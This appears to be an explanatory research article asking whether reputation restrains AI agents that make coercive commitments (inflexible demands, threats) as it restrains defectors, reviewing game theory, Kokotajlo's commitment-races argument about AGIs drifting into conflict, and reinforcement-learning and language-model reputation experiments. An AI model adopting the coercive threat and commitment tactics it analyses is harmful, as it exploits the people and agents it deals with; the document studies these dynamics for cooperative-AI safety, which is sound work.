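# Does reputation restrain coercive bargainers as it restrains defectors? Evidence from learned agents

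## Defection, coercion and the claim that reputation restrains both

Reputation is a standard explanation for why self-interested parties deal honestly with strangers. A merchant who cheats one customer loses others who hear about it, so cheating can cost more than it brings in. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has made this idea precise for games about cooperation, and computer scientists have since tested it on learned agents, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training. Some learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and receive numerical rewards for the results. Others are language models, which learn to continue text and can then bargain or play games in words.

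A bargainer can treat a partner badly without cheating. It can make a harsh demand and ensure that it cannot back down, leaving the other side to choose between a bad deal and no deal. Economists have written about this tactic since the 1950s, and some researchers worry that software will be unusually good at it, because a program can bind itself more firmly than a person can. It is much less clear that a bad reputation restrains this tactic than that it restrains cheating.

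### Three small games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting pays 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection here means taking the action that pays the player more whatever the other does, and that harms the other. Both players can follow this reasoning, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that more information would not help, since neither player is ignorant of anything. A binding promise would help, because if one player could commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other would do best to cooperate too.

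In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a pie of 10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, the split goes through; if not, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about the payoff would accept even 1, so a proposer who expects such a responder has no reason to offer more. But student proposers offer around 40 percent on average, and responders usually turn down offers below 30 percent.

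In the demand game, both players move at the same time. *Playing by the Rules* (Valković, 2022) describes two people who each write down the percentage of a cake they want, without talking to each other. A referee gives them those shares if they add up to 100 or less, and otherwise keeps the cake. With a pie of 10, claims of 5 and 5 or 8 and 2 succeed, but claims of 8 and 5 leave both players with nothing. Every pair of claims that adds up to exactly 10 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own claim. A player who expects the other to claim 8 does best to claim 2.

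So rational self-interest does not single out the equal split. Valković describes a population that has settled on 80 percent for men and 20 percent for women. A woman who asks for more gets nothing, because the man she bargains with still claims 80 percent. The unequal custom therefore persists even though everyone plays sensibly. The division depends on what each side expects the other to insist on, and a player who can fix that expectation can take most of the total.

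### Records, partners and ways out

Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as a valuable asset that an agent can put up as collateral in brief encounters. This works only if others can find out how the agent behaved and act on what they find. The record is the information about an agent's past conduct that potential partners can see, such as a full list of past moves, a single score, or only the last round. Partner choice is any rule that lets agents select, refuse or leave the agents they deal with.

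An outside option is what a bargainer gets by walking away, including the value of finding another partner. Bargaining theorists use the term in much this way. For example, *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning, 2022) studies bargaining between a buyer with a positive outside option and a seller, where either may be committed to a fixed price. A responder who accepts an offer of 2 gains 2 if they would get nothing elsewhere, but loses 2 if they could get 4 elsewhere.

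### Three ways to bind oneself

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines making a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back would be impossible or would leave one much worse off. A commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through.

A negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In the classic example, from *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for it. At a price of $17,000 the house would cost the buyer $22,000 in all, so the buyer would walk away, and a seller who knows this does best to accept $16,000. The bet works only if the seller can see it, because a hidden commitment reduces the buyer's flexibility without influencing the seller.

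A bargainer makes a coercive commitment by binding itself, visibly and in advance, to an inflexible demand or a threat so that the other side does best to give in. Coercive commitments take two forms, and a third kind of commitment resembles them but is not coercive. To illustrate the differences, suppose two sides are dividing a pie of 10 that is worth nothing to anyone until they agree.

A bargainer makes an inflexible demand when it insists on a fixed share of the gains and rejects any other deal. If an agent has committed itself to "8 or nothing" when the gains total 10, its counterpart gets 2 by agreeing and 0 by refusing. If the counterpart refuses, the demander also gets 0 and takes no further action.

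A threat is a commitment to harm the other side, at some cost to oneself, if it refuses. Suppose the agent can also destroy 4 units of the counterpart's other property at a cost of 1 to itself, and binds itself to do so unless it gets its 8. Refusal now leaves the counterpart at minus 4 instead of 0, so it would do better to accept even a demand for the whole pie. If the threat succeeds, the harm never happens. In Schelling's account, the threatener doesn't want to carry out the threat either before or after a refusal, and gains only from being bound to it.

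A defensive commitment is a commitment to refuse any deal worse than a stated fair share, without asking for more. An agent that will never take less than 5 out of 10 splits the pie evenly with a flexible partner. If its partner insists on 8, both get nothing.

The power to refuse an offer can be used to coerce or to resist coercion, and the difference depends on what counts as fair. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, ran an experiment in which people could commit in advance to rejecting offers in an ultimatum game. When only the responder can commit, she has the same incentives as a proposer, because she in effect sets the terms. The human responders exploited this power, but less than theory predicts, and they committed to less aggressive demands than proposers make.

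Commitments are also too useful to give up. A binding promise, for example, lets players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* therefore calls the ability to make commitments "dual-use", and gives the example of ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. A hacker who can credibly commit to restoring the data will collect more ransoms.

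### The commitment race

If committing first wins the larger share, everyone has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, argued that this hurry could end in disaster. His argument concerns "consequentialists", by which he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to history, such as whether somebody else's malice produced their options. He calls these agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless concern for their reputation stops them. When two of them meet, the one who commits first controls the other. In the game of Chicken, for example, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

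Suppose two agents bargain over a pie of 10, and each can either stay flexible or commit to demanding 8. Two flexible agents split the pie evenly. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent whose choice is on the left.

| | Other stays flexible | Other commits to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Commit to 8 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

An agent whose commitment becomes visible before the other has chosen gets 8, since the other's best reply is to take the remaining 2. If neither can see the other's choice and each commits with probability 0.6, committing and staying flexible both yield 3.2 on average, so neither agent has a reason to behave differently. Both then commit in 36 percent of meetings and get nothing, which lowers the average total from 10 to 6.4. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection yields more whatever the other player does, whereas committing to 8 yields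 more than staying flexible against a flexible opponent but less against a committed one.

Schelling described the same problem in 1956. He imagined people bargaining by letter in a world where the phrase "cross my heart" is absolutely binding. A letter containing the phrase commits its author on signing, before the other party has read it. If a buyer and a seller commit themselves to incompatible prices in letters that cross in the post, there is no sale.

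Kokotajlo argued that intelligent agents would be drawn early into a race to commit first. "First" in his argument means before learning of the others' commitments, and has little to do with time. An agent that has learned of another's commitment will adapt to it, but the commitment cannot move an agent that bound itself before learning of it. Each agent therefore gains by committing while still ignorant, when its ideas are least well thought out, even though all of them would do better if they studied the world and each other before committing to anything.

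Well-intentioned agents can still end up in conflict. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes two artificial general intelligences, AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's, that each resolve to punish bullies heavily and end up in all-out war. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable definitions of a fair split. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If the agents are dividing 10 units and each can use all of them, both solutions give 5 and 5. If one agent can use at most 6 units, the Nash solution still gives 5 and 5, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives that agent 3.75 and its counterpart 6.25. If each agent then insists on the definition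 that favours it, their claims total 11.25, and each sees the other as the aggressor.

He wrote that he was not certain the argument described a big problem. He considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, and replied that an AI can make a drastic commitment just by altering its code, that some AIs may be hard to retaliate against, and that reputation may matter less to them. Critics dispute whether sensible agents would ever give in to an early commitment. If they would not, there would be no advantage in committing first. The question remains unsettled. An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), offered a solution, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in it.

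### The hoped-for brake

Most bargainers meet more than one counterpart, so reputation can matter. If an agent coerces one partner and others can see it, they may deal with someone else, and the agent gains one good deal but loses many others. On this view, reputation should make coercive commitments unprofitable, as it does defection, and agents that learn from their payoffs should stop making them.

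Suppose an agent has 100 potential partners and a separate pie of 10 to divide with each. A flexible agent that splits every pie evenly earns 500. An agent committed to demanding 8 earns 8 from each partner who gives in and nothing from those who refuse or stay away. It earns 800 if everyone gives in, but if 38 stay away and the rest give in, it earns 496, less than the flexible agent. Reputation therefore restrains the committed agent only if many partners act on what they see.

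Reputation can also strengthen a coercive bargainer. Schelling observed that a union with many negotiations under way can stake its reputation on standing firm in one, because a concession there would weaken it in the others. An employer with a single plant has no such reputation to stake. Having many counterparts therefore makes the union's demand more believable. In Kokotajlo's post, reputation likewise affects the victim's behavior. A child refuses to hand over lunch money for fear of inviting more bullying later, which protects the child if the bully knows in advance that the child will refuse. The hope that reputation restrains coercion relies on other people shunning the bully, which happens in neither example.

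### What would have to carry over

The evidence that reputation restrains agents comes mostly from games in which players cooperate or defect, including experiments in which reinforcement learners pick their own partners. Studies of language models also tend to measure cooperation. *SODE* (2026), a framework for testing the social behaviour of language-model agents, pairs them with strangers who have a high, medium or low public score and compares how often they cooperate with each. *CoopEval* (2026) found reputation significantly less effective at sustaining cooperation than repeated play with the same partner. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history. So reputation does not reliably restrain even defection, and these results don't show how agents would treat a partner known for hard bargaining.

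In a population of learned agents with a given record and rule of partner choice, suppose an agent that defects in the prisoner's dilemma ends up with a lower total payoff than one that cooperates. The same agents then bargain over pies under the same record and rule. The penalty on coercion is the amount by which the total payoff of an agent that makes a coercive commitment falls below that of a flexible agent with the same potential partners and outside option. The question is whether this penalty is positive whenever defection is unprofitable, and whether it is large enough that training steers agents away from committing.

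Evidence that reputation restrains defection may not show that it restrains coercion. A list of past moves shows a defection plainly, but it shows a successful demand for 8 as a completed deal, and a successful threat is never carried out, so there is no harmful act to list. Refusing a coercive demand also leaves a player worse off in that round, while answering a defection in kind does not. With the payoffs above, a player who answers an expected defection by defecting gets 1 instead of 0, whereas a responder who turns down an offer of 2 gives up 2. The effect of reputation also depends heavily on whether players can choose other partners. A buyer with ten sellers to choose from can ignore the one who insists on 8, but a buyer with a single seller must choose between 2 and nothing, even after reading that seller's full record.

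## How reputation and partner choice punish defectors among learned agents

Reinforcement learners that pursue only their own payoffs end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma when they are paired at random. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, presented at AAAI 2020, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let such learners choose their partners, and most of them learned to cooperate. The setup is simple enough to work out what a defector loses and which agents take it away. Later researchers have varied the setup and applied the idea to language models.

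### Choosing partners by their last move

Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. At the start of every round, each agent saw every other agent's latest move and picked one agent as a partner. The chosen agent could not refuse, and any number of agents could pick the same one. The pair then played once, each knowing the other's latest move. Agents got no reward for picking a partner, so they could learn whom to pick only from the payoffs of the games that followed.

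The agents used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracketed term is the difference between the agent's new estimate of the action's value and its previous one. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, here 0.99, sets how much future rewards count. Each agent normally took the action with the highest estimate, but it made a random move 5 percent of the time and picked a random partner 10 percent of the time, so it kept trying alternatives. The agents received no bonus for fairness or for the welfare of others.

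An agent that sees one past move of its partner can follow only four fixed rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move (tit-for-tat), or do the opposite. In this experiment the partner may have made that move against any agent, so an agent can punish a partner for what it did to another agent.

The researchers averaged 14 runs and found that the populations passed through four phases. For roughly the first 2,500 episodes, the agents picked partners badly, so cooperating did not attract better partners, and almost all of them learned to defect. Then they learned to pick partners that had just cooperated and to defect against them, so exploitation rose and mutual defection fell. In the third phase, which began at about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to defect against partners whose last move was a defection, and exploitation dropped steeply. Mutual cooperation climbed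 from episode 7,500 and was the most common outcome by episode 10,000, when 90 percent of the partners that agents picked had cooperated in their last game. After about 15,000 episodes the population stabilized, with most games ending in mutual cooperation, tit-for-tat the most common rule, and total reward at its highest.

When the researchers paired the learners at random instead, the agents quickly learned to defect and kept defecting. Even when agents could choose their partners, cooperation depended on how often they made random moves. Agents that made more random moves went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end. Agents that made fewer had still not become cooperative after twice as many episodes.

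### What a defector loses

Once most agents cooperate, other agents stop picking a defector, and the partners it picks defect in return. Suppose every agent picks one partner per round and each cooperator is also picked by one other agent. A cooperator then plays two games and earns 6. A defector that nobody picks plays only the game it starts, and earns 4 against an unconditional cooperator or 1 against a tit-for-tat player. With these numbers, avoidance alone makes defectors earn less than cooperators, even if they find an unconditional cooperator every round, and retaliation widens the gap.

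The calculation assumes that the agents choosing partners cooperate, but around episode 2,500 they mostly did not. Agents already preferred cooperative partners by then, but a cooperator gets 0 from each game with a defector, no matter how many defectors choose it. Anastassacos and colleagues plotted one population from that period and found that the cooperators, although by far the most popular partners, earned about as much as everyone else. When others avoid an agent, it loses only what it would have earned from playing with them.

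Avoiding a defector did not lower the other agents' payoffs. Each of them could pick a partner in every round, and because a cooperator could play with any number of others in the same round, good partners never ran out. Retaliating did not lower an agent's payoff either, at least within the game. Much of the experiment's result depends on these two conditions, and neither has to hold when an agent faces a harsh offer instead of a defection.

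Defectors still had one advantage, because cooperators could not decline when a defector picked them. Retaliation was the only protection, and the researchers conclude that cooperation would not have emerged without tit-for-tat agents to limit what defectors could gain.

### Punishers lose their good name

Tit-for-tat agents lost some partners by providing that protection. When one of them defected against a defector, the others saw only its last move, not that the partner had deserved it, so fewer of them picked the punisher in the next round. Agents that always cooperated never had this problem. They benefited from others' punishment of defectors and earned the most of all during the third phase.

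The damage to a punisher's reputation can also spread to its partners. Suppose a tit-for-tat agent has just punished a defector and now picks a tit-for-tat partner with a clean record. Each copies the other's last move, so the punisher cooperates and the partner defects. The punisher gets 0 instead of 3, and the partner now has a defection on its record, although neither has ever defected without provocation.

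A record of single moves also has the opposite weakness. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that a selfish agent could cooperate occasionally to attract partners and then exploit them. How well this works depends on the partners. An agent that alternates between cooperating and defecting gets 0 and 4 in turn from tit-for-tat partners, an average of 2, less than the 3 it would get from steady cooperation. From unconditional cooperators it gets 3 and 4 in turn, an average of 3.5.

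Game theorists have proposed better rules for assigning reputations, which they call social norms. Under image scoring, an agent's reputation depends only on whether it cooperated or defected. Under stern judging, it also depends on the partner's reputation, and defecting against a bad partner counts as good.

| What the agent did | New reputation under image scoring | New reputation under stern judging |
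|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good partner | Good | Good |
| Defected against a good partner | Bad | Bad |
| Cooperated with a bad partner | Good | Bad |
| Defected against a bad partner | Bad | Good |

Under image scoring, agents that punish defectors lose their good reputation, so they have no reason to punish. Under stern judging, they keep it, and agents that fail to punish defectors lose theirs. Mathematical models predict that stern judging can keep a population cooperative once cooperation is established.

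### Better records, but no choice of partner

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether Q-learners would reach that cooperative state. They put ten agents into a population where a central observer labelled everyone good or bad by stern judging, with an error rate of one in a thousand. The agents met at random, saw each other's labels and chose whether to give up 1 unit of payoff so that the partner gained a benefit b. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters, and the researchers averaged 20 runs for each setting.

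Most of the learners ended up defecting. At a benefit of 5, populations with this norm did about as badly as populations with a useless one, although evolutionary models, in which agents copy whoever is doing well, predict about 70 percent cooperation. The learners sustained some cooperation, about 40 percent, only at a benefit of 10.

According to the researchers, reputation adds a good outcome without removing the bad one. If everyone cooperates with good partners and refuses bad ones, an agent that gives up 1 to keep its good label receives b from the next partner, but if everyone ignores the labels and defects, nobody rewards that label. Either pattern sustains itself once it exists. Learners start out behaving almost at random, so labels predict very little at first. Each learner also adjusts as if the others' behaviour will stay the same, and this pushes them towards ignoring the labels.

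Two remedies together made cooperation stable, even when the agents also had to learn how to label each other. The researchers added some agents that always cooperated with good partners, and they gave learners an extra reward that grew with how well their own strategy would do against a copy of itself. Neither remedy changed the record, which suggests that a well-designed record is not sufficient by itself, at least where agents cannot choose partners.

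Dasgupta and Musolesi reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment. Each agent had a public score that rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. After each game, an agent could punish another. Punishing a defector raised the punisher's score by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. Populations of five agents played 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. In some populations, every agent used the scores to pick a partner at the start of each episode. As in the earlier experiment, the chosen agent could not refuse.

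An agent that punished another lost 10 units, and its target lost 3. The researchers gave the punisher back 7 units for punishing a defector in one version and 12 in the other, leaving it with a net loss of 3 or a net gain of 2. When punishing a defector meant a net loss, no population learned to cooperate, because the agents never learned to punish. The gain in reputation and the better partners it might bring did not make up for the loss, even in populations with partner choice. All populations learned to cooperate once agents gained 2 units by punishing a defector. Reputation scores without punishment did not produce cooperation.

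This result is less encouraging than the one from 2019, which may be partly because agents lost more by punishing. A tit-for-tat agent punishes by defecting, which is the better reply to a defector anyway. Here punishment was a separate act that lost the agent more reward than it gained, and the benefits of a good reputation did not make up the difference.

Among the populations that cooperated, some allowed only direct punishment, in which the two players in a game punish each other, while others allowed third-party punishment, in which an outsider punishes a player. Populations with third-party punishment cooperated more. Populations with direct punishment and partner choice earned the highest total reward, because their agents nearly stopped punishing once few defectors were left. Third-party punishers kept punishing some cooperators by mistake, and each mistake reduced the two agents'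 combined reward by 13 units. With either kind of punishment, agents that could choose their partners learned to pick cooperators almost every time.

In all these populations, the researchers themselves wrote the rule that separates justified from unjustified punishment. The rule is easy to write for the prisoner's dilemma, where the target has either cooperated or defected. It would be harder to write for a bargainer that rejects an offer, because whether the rejection was justified depends on which offers count as fair.

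### Reputation inside the learning rule

In most of this work, reputation influences whom an agent meets or what its partner does. In *Emergence of cooperation* (August 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues instead built it into how agents learn. Their model places 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, where each plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets 1 + b and its partner gets −b, so b measures the temptation to defect. Cooperating raises an agent's reputation and defecting lowers it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

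An agent in this model learns from a weighted average of its own payoff and its neighbours' average payoff. The weight on the neighbours' payoff equals their average reputation. If their average reputation is 0.8, their payoff has 80 percent of the weight, and if it is zero, the agent learns only from its own payoff.

Switching from defection to cooperation lowers an agent's own average payoff by b and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + b)/4. If R is the neighbours' average reputation, the formula gives cooperation the larger immediate reward when R(1 + b)/4 is larger than (1 − R)b, which means when R is above 4b/(1 + 5b). At a temptation of 0.42, this threshold is about 0.54. Agents have a reason to cooperate when R is above the threshold, which raises reputations further, and a reason to defect when R is below it, which lowers them.

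The simulations show the sudden change one would expect from such feedback. Populations could reach full cooperation at temptations up to 0.42 but collapsed into full defection when the temptation was much higher. In between, at 0.47, the result depended on the random starting conditions. Some runs ended with almost no cooperation and others with about 80 percent.

Agents in this model cannot leave a neighbour or choose a new one, and reputable agents do not shun a defector. A defector among reputable neighbours does worse because the modellers made its reward depend on how its neighbours fare. The model therefore provides little evidence about whether self-interested agents would learn to avoid a bad partner.

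### Language models that meet at random

Language models can read a record without special training, so experimenters can describe a game to them and watch them play. *CoopEval*, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without a reasoning step. All date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The developers instructed each model to maximize its own points.

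The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to pay into a common pot, which grows by half and is split equally among all three. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each does best to name a number just below the other's. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

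The developers compared play with no added mechanism, repeated play with the same partner, and two versions of a reputation system. In both reputation versions, the benchmark drew new partners at random every round, and each model saw the results of its partner's last three rounds. The fuller version also showed the recent rounds of the partner's earlier partners and of the agents they had met. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another.

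The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Game | No mechanism | Repeated play | Reputation, partner's record | Reputation, fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
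| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| All four games | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Reputation helped a good deal in the trust game and did nothing in the traveler's dilemma. The fuller record did worse than the shorter one in every game. This is surprising because the developers prove that the fuller record can support complete cooperation among rational players if the game is likely enough to continue. Their proof uses a rule much like stern judging. Everyone starts out good, an agent turns bad only by defecting against a partner in good standing, and players cooperate with the good and defect against the bad. To apply the rule, a player has to know whether the agents its partner defected against were in good standing, and the fuller record adds that information.

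The models had the information but didn't use it. The models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with recent cooperators than with newcomers, so a good record brought little benefit. The developers also had GPT-5.2 sort the reasons the models gave for their choices. Under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58 percent of their explanations and never mentioned reciprocity, meaning rewarding or punishing a partner's behaviour in kind.

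A further test in the prisoner's dilemma casts doubt on whether concern for the future produced what cooperation there was. Reputation matters more to an agent that expects to play many more rounds, so cooperation should rise with the chance of another round. With the shorter record, however, the average payoff fell from 1.54 when that chance was 70 percent to 1.32 when it was 90 percent, on a scale where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. The developers suggest that the models may have trouble with long histories, since records covering fewer rounds also tended to help, but this would not explain why payoffs were lower when another round was more likely.

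In the public goods game, defectors may have come out ahead. Under reputation, the two versions of Gemini were the only models of the six that did not free-ride heavily in the opening round. With the shorter record they had the lowest payoffs, averaging 1.01 each, while Qwen3-30B, which tended to defect early, earned 1.22. With the fuller record, the reasoning version of Gemini earned 0.95, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected throughout. This is a hint at most, because the traveler's dilemma does not show the same pattern and each combination was run only three times. But it is what one would expect if a bad record did little harm to the model that had it.

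Agents in *CoopEval* could not avoid a partner with a bad record, so the only penalty for having one was that partners might defect, and they often defected against good agents too. Two other mechanisms worked better than reputation or repetition. Players scored 0.70 when they could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that attached payments to moves. Both mechanisms let players vote on the terms and then bind themselves in advance, which is a non-coercive use of commitment.

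### Language models that cut their links

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave language models the choice that was missing from *CoopEval*. In their system, RepuNet, twenty agents build a network of links among themselves. After meeting a partner, an agent writes a short description of the partner's conduct, scores it between −1 and 1, and decides whether to keep a link for future meetings. Each agent also writes down how it thinks others see it. An agent that reacts strongly to an encounter can gossip about it to a third agent, which judges how credible the gossip is and may cut a link because of it.

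Ten of the agents had descriptions telling them to put their own gain first, even at others' expense, and the other ten had descriptions calling them altruistic. All of them ran on GPT-4o mini, and they played in three scenarios. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. In the second, residents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that would benefit everyone but inconvenience each participant. In the third, a trustee proposed how to share the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepted, the investment doubled, and the trustee could then keep or break the agreement.

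The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table gives the cooperation rate over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs. In the energy scenario, this is the share of residents who take part, and in the investment scenario, it is the rate of successful investments.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
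| No gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

These rates are more striking given the agents' assigned characters. If all twenty agents moved equally often, a rate of 0.93 means that the selfish agents cooperated in at least 86 percent of their moves, even if the altruists always did. At a rate of 0.09, the altruists cooperated in at most 18 percent of theirs. In a longer version of the paper, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) repeated the prisoner's dilemma with two other models. Cooperation rose from 0.10 to 0.95 with Qwen3 plus and from 0.25 to 0.95 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the effect isn't limited to one model.

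Exploiters also became isolated. Agents started without links, and in the prisoner's dilemma and the energy programme, those with high reputations gradually formed dense clusters, leaving those with low reputations at the edges. In the investment scenario, the clusters grew until they included every agent with a high reputation. Without the reputation system, links stayed sparse in the prisoner's dilemma, residents in the energy programme connected with almost anyone, and clusters of investors and trustees formed and then fell apart.

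The evidence that exploiters become isolated is weaker than the evidence on cooperation rates. The network pictures show only one of five runs for each scenario, and Ren and colleagues don't report how many exploiters ended up alone or how much payoff they lost. They also didn't test agents that kept reputations but could not choose partners, so the improvement in cooperation may owe as much to the instruction to think about one's own reputation as to the threat of losing partners. The results differ sharply from those of *CoopEval*, but the models, instructions, assigned characters and form of the record differ too, so the gap can't safely be attributed to partner choice alone. The 2019 experiment with Q-learners is a cleaner comparison because the researchers switched partner choice on and off.

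Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points, so most of the effect came from agents' judgments of partners they had met themselves. Direct experience can be largely sufficient among twenty agents, but in a large population, where most meetings are between strangers, an exploiter's victims would have to warn others. These agents were not much inclined to do so. In the energy scenario, about 90 percent of their gossip was positive.

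### What the experiments measured and left out

| Study | What agents could go by | How agents met | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues (2019) | Partner's last move | Each picked a partner | Outcomes of games, share of picks that went to cooperators, total reward, reward by strategy in sample episodes |
| Anastassacos and colleagues (2021) | A good or bad label | At random | Cooperation |
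| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Past moves and a public score | Each picked a partner, or at random | Cooperation, punishment, choice of partners, total reward |
| Zhao and colleagues | Neighbours' moves and reputations | Fixed neighbours | Cooperation, reputation |
| *CoopEval* | Partner's last three rounds, or more | At random | Payoffs, choices, stated reasons |
| Ren and colleagues | Own opinions and gossip | Through links the agents built | Cooperation, reputation, links |

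These measures suit the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that cooperates has treated its partner well and one that defects has not. They are less useful for judging a bargainer, because none of the experiments measured how large a share an agent demanded, and agents can cooperate often while dividing the gains very unevenly. Even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, extortion strategies cooperate often enough to keep the other side cooperating while taking the larger share of the gains.

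The agents in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment also could not make threats. They could harm each other by giving up some of their own reward, and early on they often harmed cooperators. But they could not announce the harm in advance and commit to inflicting it unless the target gave in. They decided on punishment after the game, when it could no longer change what the target had done.

These experiments rarely let agents refuse a deal. In the two where reinforcement learners picked partners, a chosen partner had to play. In the others with reinforcement learners, chance or the grid decided who met. At most, these learners could avoid a defector by picking someone else. None could reject the terms of a deal and lose the deal as a result.

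The investment scenario in RepuNet comes closest to bargaining, because the trustee proposed a division and the investor could reject it. Suppose an investor puts in 10 units, which become 20, and the trustee has proposed to return 11 and keep 9, which is nine tenths of the gain. If the trustee returns the 11 units as promised, it has honoured the agreement as fully as if it had promised and returned 15.

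## Why refusing a coercive demand costs more than punishing a defector

The investor in that last example gains 1 unit by accepting the trustee's proposal and nothing by rejecting it. An investor who thinks nine tenths is too much must therefore give up 1 unit to deprive the trustee of 9. Punishing a defector in the prisoner's dilemma requires no such sacrifice.

The table compares the payoffs from facing a defector, in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, with the payoffs from facing a demand of "8 or nothing" over a pie of 10.

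| | Defecting against a defector | Refusing a demand for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from going along | 0 | 2 |
| Payoff from punishing | 1 | 0 |
| Effect on the punisher | gains 1 | loses 2 |
| Effect on the other side | loses 3 | loses 8 |

If a reinforcement learner tries retaliating against a defector, it does better than before, so it retaliates more often. If it tries refusing a demand for 8, it gets 0 instead of 2, so it refuses less often, unless refusing brings it something later. So the training that teaches agents to retaliate against defectors can also teach them to give in to coercive bargainers.

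### How many refusals make a demand unprofitable

Suppose a fraction q of partners retaliate against a defector and the rest cooperate with it. The defector then averages 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, per game. A cooperator gets 3 from either kind of partner. The two are equal when 4 − 3q = 3, so defectors average more than cooperators only if fewer than a third of partners retaliate.

A bargainer who demands 8 earns 8 per completed deal, and one who splits evenly earns 5. The demander therefore earns less in total only if it completes fewer than 62.5 percent as many deals. If both have the same number of potential counterparts and everyone accepts an even split, more than 37.5 percent of them must refuse or avoid the demander for it to earn less.

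Restraining coercion takes only slightly more punishers than restraining defection, three eighths compared with a third. But they are harder to find, because refusing a demand goes against the refuser's immediate interest, while retaliating against a defector serves the retaliator's. The same calculation for other demands shows how the two quantities trade off.

| Demand | Share of counterparts that must refuse | What each refuser gives up | Refusers' total loss per 100 meetings |
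|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.7% | 4 | 67 |
| 7 | 28.6% | 3 | 86 |
| 8 | 37.5% | 2 | 75 |
| 9 | 44.4% | 1 | 44 |

A demand for 6 becomes unprofitable if slightly more than one in six counterparts refuse it, but each one who refuses gives up 4. Refusing a demand for 9 means giving up only 1, but nearly half of all counterparts must refuse to make that demand unprofitable.

The condition concerns completed deals, and a refusal reduces those only if the demander can't quickly replace the lost one. Suppose that approaching a counterpart takes one round and carrying out a deal takes nine. A fair dealer whom everyone accepts earns 5 every ten rounds. A demander of 8 whom only one counterpart in seven accepts spends an average of seven rounds searching and nine dealing, so it earns 8 every sixteen rounds. That is the same rate as the fair dealer's, even though six of every seven counterparts refuse.

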